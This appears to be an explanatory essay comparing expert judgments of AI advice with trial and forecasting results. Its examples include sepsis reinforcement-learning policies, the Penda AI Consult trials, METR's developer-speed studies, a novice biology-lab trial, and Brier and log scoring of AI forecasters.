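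In silent running, the software makes recommendations for current patients, but doctors don't see the recommendations. This can expose a poor system before anyone relies on it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system already in wide use. The model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct.

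A trial is worth running when the result could change what doctors do and many patients stand to benefit. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, 250,000 people in the UK had sepsis each year and 48,000 of them died, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*. Saving one more patient in every 100 would prevent 2,500 deaths a year, so a trial with several thousand patients would be worthwhile even if the treatment had only a one-in-ten chance of working. A clinic can reverse a change to appointment times the next day, so advice about them may need only a silent run and a cautious start.

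### Why past records mislead

Doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning on hospital records to look for better doses. Every four hours, their system assigned each patient to one of 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses. It tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. On a scale from −100 for death to 100 for survival, the researchers estimated a value of 84.5 for the AI system's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'.

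No patient had been treated on the system's advice. The estimate came from off-policy evaluation, which uses the records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how another would have performed. The researchers used importance sampling, which gives each patient a weight. For each treatment decision, they divided the probability that the AI policy would choose the treatment the patient received by the probability that doctors would choose it. They multiplied each patient's ratios to get the weight, then took a weighted average of the outcomes.

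Suppose a patient had two treatment decisions, and the doctors made the AI system's preferred choice both times. If doctors make that choice for half of similar patients at the first decision and a fifth at the second, the patient's weight is (1 ÷ 0.5) × (1 ÷ 0.2), or 10. The patient represents ten who would have received the same treatment under the AI policy. But if the policy always picks a single treatment at each decision and the doctors departed from it even once, one of the ratios is zero and the patient drops out of the estimate.

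If doctors agree with the AI system 70% of the time, they will agree with it 13 times in a row for only about 1% of patients. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a similar sepsis policy on one of the same databases. Only about 25 of the 3,855 test patients counted toward the estimate. Even if those 25 had equal weights, one extra death would move the estimated death rate by four percentage points.

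Patients whose treatment matched the AI's recommendations may also be unusual. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' analyses, the best policy appeared to be never giving fluids or vasopressors. Only patients who had received neither matched that policy, and they were less ill to begin with.

As a second piece of evidence, Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI system's advice. But Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own policy, a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so large departures from almost any modest recommendation will be associated with more deaths. Because good and bad policies both produce this pattern, its likelihood ratio as evidence that a policy is good is close to 1.

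In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment in the original study too. They also built their own version of the system, which recommended no treatment for one patient during much of a 15-hour period when the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum.

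Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the re-creation was a different model trained on far fewer patients, and that one patient proves little. Both objections are fair, but they don't make the original estimate more reliable. Komorowski and colleagues also accepted that little can be inferred from the records when the AI system and the doctors disagree, which are the only cases where its advice would change treatment. They described the system as nowhere near ready for clinical use.

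Larger databases do not solve the problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) tested AI policies for preventing blood clots on the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. One policy appeared to outperform the physicians (p = 0.0002). But its score was based on patients' health after three months, which depends heavily on how ill they were on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the outcomes predicted from patients' initial condition, the estimated gain fell by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Rhee estimates that the correction would also remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, which is too little to explain the drop.

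Replay can also hide faults caused by how researchers prepare the records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, found that models trained on decisions at fixed intervals can adapt poorly when the timing varies. Standard evaluation on records divided into the same intervals does not detect this.

Researchers have since moved the AI Clinician closer to patients in two studies. In the first, they showed its recommendations to off-duty intensive care doctors. In the second, according to Veeva, the system runs in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes the bedside stage as a test of acceptability and technical feasibility before future trials. Neither study can therefore show whether the system saves lives.

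*Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* describes a separate randomized trial that compares giving less fluid and earlier vasopressors with giving more fluid first. The result will provide evidence about the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, but not about the doses it picks for individual patients.

### How many patients a trial needs

If a fraction p₁ of patients die under current practice and p₂ under the new treatment, the number of patients needed in each arm is about

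n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power. To detect a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%, a trial needs 7.84 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200, patients per arm. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% requires about 13,500 per arm, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

Randomizing individual patients is often impractical for AI advice. A doctor who sees recommendations for some patients may learn from them and treat the others differently, which shrinks the difference between the arms. Researchers can randomize whole clinics instead, but patients at the same clinic share doctors and routines, so their outcomes are slightly correlated. With m patients per clinic and a correlation of r, the required number of patients increases by a factor of

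1 + (m − 1)r

With 50 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the trial needs about 6,400 patients per arm, from 128 clinics. Fifty patients at one clinic provide about as much information as 25 independent patients. The same arithmetic applies to experts who share errors.

Recruiting more patients at each clinic does little to reduce the number of clinics needed. With 500 patients per clinic, each arm would still need 71 clinics and about 35,000 patients. The minimum is about 64 clinics per arm, however many patients each one recruits.

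A crossover design can reduce the number of hospitals a trial needs. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial in which hospitals switch between two rules for when to add a second vasopressor. Researchers can then compare each hospital's results under the two rules, so lasting differences between hospitals don't affect the comparison. The design works less well for testing AI advice if doctors remember what they learned from it after the switch.

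### Testing the advice or the people who use it

If doctors can override an AI system, a trial tests the doctors and the system together. The results may be much better or worse than if the doctors had always followed the system's advice.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first ran an AI system for treating sepsis on the records of 6,928 patients. Its advice appeared better than the doctors' decisions overall, but it did significantly worse in complex cases by two of four measures of complexity. They then gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex cases each. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment, so this part of the study measured agreement with expert judgment rather than survival.

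Physicians without the AI system chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time. Those who saw its single recommended treatment did so 56.3% of the time, although always following the recommendation would have produced a top-rated choice only 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, physicians often did well by choosing a dose close to the recommended one. Several said the advice had made them think harder about the case. A good result from a trial of this system would support showing its advice to physicians, but not letting it control an infusion pump.

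Overrides can also hide the benefit of good advice. Suppose following an AI system would cut deaths from 10% to 8%, but doctors follow it for only half of their patients, chosen more or less at random. Deaths would fall only to 9%, and a trial with 3,200 patients per arm would probably miss the improvement. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) therefore recommends recording overrides and stating in advance how the analysis will treat them.

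The main analysis of a trial should compare everyone assigned to the AI system with everyone assigned to current practice, including patients whose doctors ignored the advice. Comparing only patients whose doctors followed the advice with those whose doctors did not brings back the main weakness of past records, because doctors choose when to follow it. In a study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, patients whose doctors acted on an alert within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than patients whose alerts went unaddressed. Part of that gap may exist because doctors respond faster when sepsis is obvious and treatable.

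### Updates and null results

A drug's formula normally stays the same throughout a trial, but AI developers may want to update their software every few weeks. If they replace the system halfway through a trial with 3,200 patients per arm, each version is tested with only 1,600 per arm. The trial then has about 51% power to detect a fall from 10% to 8% for either version alone.

The simplest solution is to freeze the software until the trial ends. If an update is necessary, for example to fix a dangerous bug, the researchers should record which version advised on each patient and run both versions on the same past cases. If the two give identical advice for 99% of patients, death rates under the two versions can differ by at most one percentage point, provided these patients are similar to those in the trial. If they disagree often, the new version needs its own trial. Hospitals also change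 after a trial, and Zhao recommends a review, a return to the earlier system or a new prospective evaluation if patients or practice change materially.

A null result is stronger evidence against a treatment when the trial is larger. The 95% interval shows which effects the trial has excluded. Suppose 10% of patients die in each arm. With 3,200 patients per arm, the interval runs from about 1.5 percentage points fewer deaths with the AI system to 1.5 points more. This rules out the hoped-for fall of two points but not a fall of one, which would still save many lives. With 300 patients per arm, the interval is about 4.8 points either way, so the trial provides almost no evidence about whether the system achieves the two-point fall.

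In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment, physicians who saw the recommended treatment had a 9-point advantage over unaided physicians. The advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so the result leaves open whether the advice had an effect.

### Rentosertib, from target to Phase 3

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a progressive and often fatal scarring of the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein called TNIK as a target and to design a drug, now called rentosertib, that blocks it. Going from target to drug candidate took about 18 months.

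Specialists had reason to find the idea plausible because TNIK passes on signals that promote scarring. But other plausible targets for this disease had failed in patients, so plausibility was weak evidence. The drug then reduced scarring in animals, and it was safe enough in a Phase 1 trial with 78 healthy volunteers for testing to continue. Neither result could show that it helped people with the disease.

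*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* summarizes the next test, a Phase 2a trial in China. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Their main purpose was to assess safety, but they also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

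The difference of 118.7 mL is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 200 mL, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −12 to 249 mL. The 60 mg group was also one of three that took the drug, and even if none of the three schedules worked, the best result among them would exceed the placebo result by about 40 mL on average by chance.

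Reported side effects included liver problems, diarrhea and low potassium, but the trial was too small to reveal much about rare harms. A side effect that appeared in none of the roughly 53 patients who took the drug could still affect 5% of patients in general. The trial also measured lung capacity after 12 weeks, which is a proxy outcome, while patients most want to know whether they will live longer or feel better.

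This evidence was strong enough to justify a larger trial but not routine prescribing of rentosertib. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of a Phase 3 trial in July. The first patient received the drug or a placebo on September 9, according to the company's later announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*. Until the trial has results, a lung specialist can doubt that rentosertib works without contradicting any strong evidence.

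### When experts may refuse or stop a trial

Experts may rightly refuse a trial if there is no real uncertainty about which arm would do better. For example, a hospital shouldn't randomize patients with bacterial sepsis to an AI system that withholds antibiotics. Likewise, if good trials have already shown that an AI system's advice saves lives, withholding that advice from a control group needs a strong justification.

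Medical ethicists use the term equipoise for real uncertainty among informed specialists. A trial can still be ethical when one doctor is certain that an AI recommendation is wrong, if the profession as a whole remains divided. Komorowski and colleagues' reply lists basic questions about sepsis that decades of research have not settled, including how much fluid a patient needs and when to start vasopressors. Earlier randomized trials found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets. An expert's dislike of an AI dose is therefore a poor reason to block a trial if the dose is within the range that doctors already use.

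Some recommendations, such as leaving dangerously low blood pressure untreated for hours, are too dangerous to test on patients. Jeter and colleagues call it "patently unethical" to let an AI system learn by trial and error on real patients, and few doctors would disagree. But a trial can test a fixed set of recommendations, with the dangerous ones removed and doctors free to intervene. Researchers can also add the new treatment to the standard one. Patients in the rentosertib trial, for example, did not have to give up their usual medicines to take part.

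An independent committee should review a trial's results at planned points and be able to stop the trial. Suppose that after 100 patients in each arm, 14 have died in the AI arm and 10 in the other. If the treatments were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur more than 40% of the time, so it is a weak reason to stop. If the deaths are 140 and 100 after 1,000 patients in each arm, a gap at least that large would occur less than 1% of the time, and the committee should probably stop the trial.

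The committee needs to set its stopping limits beforehand, because repeated checks produce false alarms in trials just as they do in chess matches. It can reasonably demand less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, because delaying a good treatment by stopping too early is less serious than continuing a bad one from which volunteers could die.

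## When trials and expert reviews of the same advice disagree

AI advice rarely goes through both an expert review and a test of what happens when people follow it. In the studies that did both, experts usually judged the advice more useful than the results showed. Some of those results are strong enough to outweigh the experts' judgment, but others come from trials that could not have detected a realistic benefit.

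### Better records, but no clear gain in health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and a year's internship instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red warning but can ignore the advice.

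Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda, which had randomly chosen half of its clinical officers to use AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. All 36 officers with AI Consult who answered a survey said it had improved their care.

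The patients' reports showed no clear difference. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a gap that could easily be chance. Penda had no answer from about 60% of patients. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later tested patient outcomes on a larger scale in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomizing 103 officers, who saw 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

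After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups had different mixes of patients. At the busiest clinic, for example, officers with AI Consult saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401.

Expert reviewers again preferred the AI group's work. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) takes its headline from this finding, although the trial's main measure was treatment failure.

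One possible explanation for the disagreement is that the reviewers could judge only what the officers had written down. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the first study the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. A fuller note can make the same care look better, and measures that depend less on note quality showed no clear improvement. Among patients with a fever in the later trial, 42% of the AI group and 46% of the control group received correct antibiotic treatment, which for some patients meant no antibiotics. These groups were small, however.

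Officers also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers followed the advice fully in about 20% of cases and not at all in 23%. Coaching officers to act on the warnings may help. In the first month of the earlier study, treatment errors were 4% lower in the AI group. The 13% reduction came after Penda had made the tool faster and begun the coaching.

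The later trial was also too small to detect the benefit suggested by the physicians' ratings. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. If half of all failures result from officers' mistakes and AI Consult prevents 16% of those, failures would fall only from 2% to 1.84%. A trial of this size would have less than a 10% chance of detecting that fall. A reliable test would need about 115,000 patients in each group, even ignoring the similarity between patients of the same officer. The null result makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it is almost no evidence against a small one. A small benefit could be worth having, since the model cost about four cents per patient.

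Follow-up can also be too short. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, an officer says that without AI Consult she would have missed an infant's possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Much of the benefit of finding such a defect could come long after a 14-day follow-up ends.

In one respect the physicians' judgment was a better guide than the patients' behavior. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients apparently felt better served when they left with more medicine. A clinic that judged its clinicians by how many patients went elsewhere would therefore reward overprescribing. Unnecessary antibiotics can cause side effects and promote resistant bacteria, and a follow-up call a week later would reveal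 little of that harm.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested whether experts could recognize good research ideas before anyone had tried them. In an earlier study, specialists in natural language processing had rated ideas from human researchers and from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to other researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea and writing a short paper on it. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

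| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness, before the experiment | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Effectiveness, after the experiment | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall, before | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Overall, after | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost significantly more points than the human ones, but it is less certain that they ended up with lower scores. The difference in final scores was statistically significant when Si and colleagues treated all 181 reviews as independent, but not when they used one average score per project. The second method is sounder because reviews of the same project are not independent.

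The first reviewers had often assumed that the experiments would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if its experiments worked, but that this was hard to predict. Reviewers who saw the results also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI ideas originally included studies with human raters, and in six projects the researchers replaced these with cheaper automatic scoring. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusion.

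The final scores in this study are still expert opinions, though of completed experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used measured results instead. The researchers gave experts and a language model descriptions of two methods from a published AI paper and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts predicted the result for each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The model, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on past results and given a tool for finding related papers, was right 64.4% of the time.

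With only 45 pairs, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 35% to 63% for the experts and 50% to 77% for the model. The model was right on 77% of all 1,585 pairs, but the experts didn't attempt the full set. The untrained models did about as badly as the experts. *SciPredict* compared predictions of laboratory results and found leading models about as accurate as human experts, but poor at distinguishing their reliable predictions from their unreliable ones.

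Wen and colleagues also report that individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, which is only slightly more than chance would produce and so is weak evidence of a shared understanding of what works. Each expert's own vote counted toward the majority, and by the same measure five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time.

Experts' enthusiasm for an untested research idea is therefore weak evidence that it will work. Their doubts are probably weak evidence against it too, since an expert who picks the worse of two methods has underrated the better one. When a small pilot experiment is affordable, it will often be more informative than another round of reviews.

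### The same advice in different hands

Good advice can have different effects depending on who receives it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half of them could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp between May and November 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. The businesses included food sellers, farms and car washes, and 80% of the owners had never used a generative AI tool.

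Otis and colleagues could not detect an average effect of the adviser on revenue and profit. When they split the sample, high performers did about 15% better with the adviser and low performers about 8% worse. If the groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 3.5%, which is hard to detect when business results vary so much.

The advice helped one group of business owners and harmed the other, although both groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out. A panel of business experts would probably have rated both groups' advice similarly, and could not have predicted the different results from the text alone.

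Results for subgroups are less reliable than a trial's main result, and the technology is now old. But a lender planning to offer such an adviser to struggling businesses should test it on them, even if consultants approve of its advice.

### How much faster does AI make programmers?

METR's first trial of AI programming tools, in early 2025, contradicted expert predictions. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while outside experts in economics and machine learning expected cuts of 39% and 38%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterward, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

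In a later post, METR (2025) considered its finding that people misjudge AI's effect on their speed much more robust than its finding that AI slows developers down. The study measured the slowdown with early 2025 tools and developers working on code they knew very well. It is no longer a useful estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed.

In follow-up results that METR (2026) published in February, developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks that AI probably did speed up developers by late 2025, and that the true gain could be much larger than these figures.

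The main problem was that developers kept some tasks out of the experiment. A participant in the first trial had already described doing this in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. He left out important or daunting tasks because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, where AI might have saved him more time.

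Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for 50 of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds from the trial 40 of the tasks that AI would speed up, AI speeds up only 10 of the remaining 60, and the measured saving is about 8%. Randomization can't correct for the withheld tasks, because it only ensures a fair comparison among the tasks in the trial.

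Surveying people directly avoids this problem but brings back the earlier one. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the first trial. The experts who predicted large time savings in 2025 may therefore be right about today's tools, even though they were wrong about the tools and tasks in that trial.

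### Novices in a biology laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own areas, according to a METR post (2026) by a senior author of the trial described next. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI also raised novices' accuracy on written tests from about 5% to over 17%. Biosecurity specialists worried that such help would also let untrained people carry out dangerous laboratory work.

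Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it.

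Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives the median forecasts.

| Forecasters | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
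| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest from the result. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and that this was a single trial. The virologists may have forgotten how hard basic techniques are for a beginner, but the survey did not test that explanation.

Two observations may explain why the written tests were a poor guide. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text can't. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

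Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The null result is therefore weak evidence against a doubling, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, and stronger evidence against a tripling, with a ratio of about 0.3. But the same data are very strong evidence against the median forecast, which was that 27% of people with AI would complete the tasks. If that were the true rate, the chance that four or fewer of 77 would succeed would be less than one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about 0.4%.

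The experts may still have been right that AI helped. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. Because the same people passed through the stages in sequence, the 21 leads are not independent evidence. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers designed an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.6. Newer models and more practiced users could do better, so the result is not a safe upper limit on the current risk.

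### Weighing a disagreement

Researchers tend to run trials on tools that someone already considers promising, so trials can easily expose excessive optimism but rarely reveal a false rejection. These studies therefore don't establish that experts are generally too generous to AI. Estimating how often experts reject good advice requires testing some of the advice they reject, where that is safe.

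A disappointing trial contradicts the experts only if its 95% interval excludes the benefit they predicted. The interval in METR's first trial excluded the 38% time saving that machine learning experts expected. The interval in the later Penda trial did not exclude a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure. The physicians could therefore be right that clinical officers with AI Consult make fewer errors and that some patients benefit.

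This comparison is easier if the experts give a numerical prediction before the trial ends, as Parry and colleagues' forecasters did. Otherwise, experts who only expected the AI to "help" can claim support from almost any result. The researchers should also ask them separately whether the advice is sound, whether people will follow it, and how much following it will change the outcome. A physician may be able to answer the first question very well but have little basis for answering the other two. If sound advice fails because people ignore it, better training or a better interface may be the right response.

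Such trials are slow, which is a serious limitation. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while it ran. Its senior author therefore proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check the faster tests that companies can repeat for every model. If a written test greatly overstated the help that beginners received in the last trial, a high score for the next model deserves a similar discount, at least until a new trial shows that the models or their users have improved.

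## Scoring AI forecasts against what happened

When an AI system and an expert assign probabilities to the same future events, anyone can score the forecasts once the outcomes are known, without running a trial. The arithmetic is simple, but luck affects each result so much that a fair comparison can take thousands of questions. Testers can also let the answers leak into the test without noticing.

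### Two scoring rules

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, recommend reporting at least two scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise.

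| Event | AI system's forecast | Brier | Log | Expert's forecast | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cut: happened | 80% | 0.04 | −0.22 | 95% | 0.0025 | −0.05 |
| Bill passes: happened | 70% | 0.09 | −0.36 | 90% | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Ceasefire holds: did not happen | 40% | 0.16 | −0.51 | 80% | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| Average | | 0.097 | −0.36 | | 0.218 | −0.59 |

The expert did better on two of the three questions but worse overall, because of one confident mistake. If the expert had given the ceasefire a 99% chance, the Brier score for that question would have risen from 0.64 to 0.98, and the log score would have fallen from −1.61 to −4.61. The log score is therefore the better choice when a confident mistake would be disastrous.

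Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a Brier score of 0.21 from saying so and 0.30 from claiming certainty. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% doesn't have this property, since forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same.

### Calibration and discrimination

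A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes a lot of forecasts, because out of 20 events that each have a 70% chance, anywhere from 10 to 18 could easily happen.

A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the 100 succeeds, but the forecast is uninformative. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but is more helpful. This forecaster has better discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events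 that don't. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and it improves from 0.0099 for the first forecaster to 0.0085 for the second.

An average Brier score, where lower is better, also depends on the mix of questions. Paleka and colleagues describe a test in which half the questions are coin flips and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the coin flips scores about 0.10, which looks better. An organization that mainly worries about rare disasters should score those questions separately.

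### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and the difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 from one question to the next. At the usual 5% threshold and 80% power, detecting a true average gap of 0.01 takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2² ÷ 0.01²

or about 3,100 independent questions. A gap of 0.02 takes about 800.

Gaps of this size matter in practice. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the best language models improved by 0.015 points in the year to October 2025, and superforecasters then led by 0.017. Detecting that lead would take about 1,100 questions under the assumption above.

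The questions also have to be independent, and many are not. Suppose the 3,100 questions fall into 31 groups of 100, and each group depends largely on one event, such as an election. If the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the formula used earlier for patients at the same clinic gives an effective sample size of about 280 questions. With a correlation of 0.5, it gives about 60.

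Gambling can also help a forecaster win when many questions depend on the same event. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that either party could win with equal probability. An honest forecaster gives 50% to everything and scores 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and gives 90% to everything that would follow from that party's victory. The gambler scores 0.01 if the guess is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The average, 0.41, is much worse than the honest forecaster's score, but the gambler still has an even chance of beating the honest forecaster. If dozens of systems enter a contest, the one at the top may well be a lucky gambler. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. They recommend testing over several separate periods, because a gambler is unlikely to be lucky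 in all of them.

### What long records showed about experts

Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, which began in the 1980s when he noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He collected checkable economic and political predictions from a widening range of experts and waited to see which came true. He published the result in 2005, and Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, summarizes it as specialists doing barely better than "dart-throwing chimps".

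The result shows that explaining events well is poor evidence that someone can predict them. Without the scores, this would have gone unnoticed because the experts were fluent.

Later tournaments showed that some people forecast much better than others. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a contest between research teams, and Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, identified its superforecasters by their records. A company called Good Judgment grew out of the project. According to a copy of the company's track-record page on Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters beat the competing teams by 35% to 72% and were over 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The company sells forecasts and chose these comparisons, so the exact margins deserve some caution.

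### AI systems against the best human forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, tests them on ForecastBench, which asks only about events that have not yet happened. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and software generates the rest from data such as share prices and conflict statistics. Someone who always says 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford gives 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, the same as the AI system's average in the three-question example.

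The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced the result in July 2026. A test of equal accuracy between superforecasters and the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, gave p = 0.41, so the data don't show a difference. The institute cautions that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for differences in question difficulty. This adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

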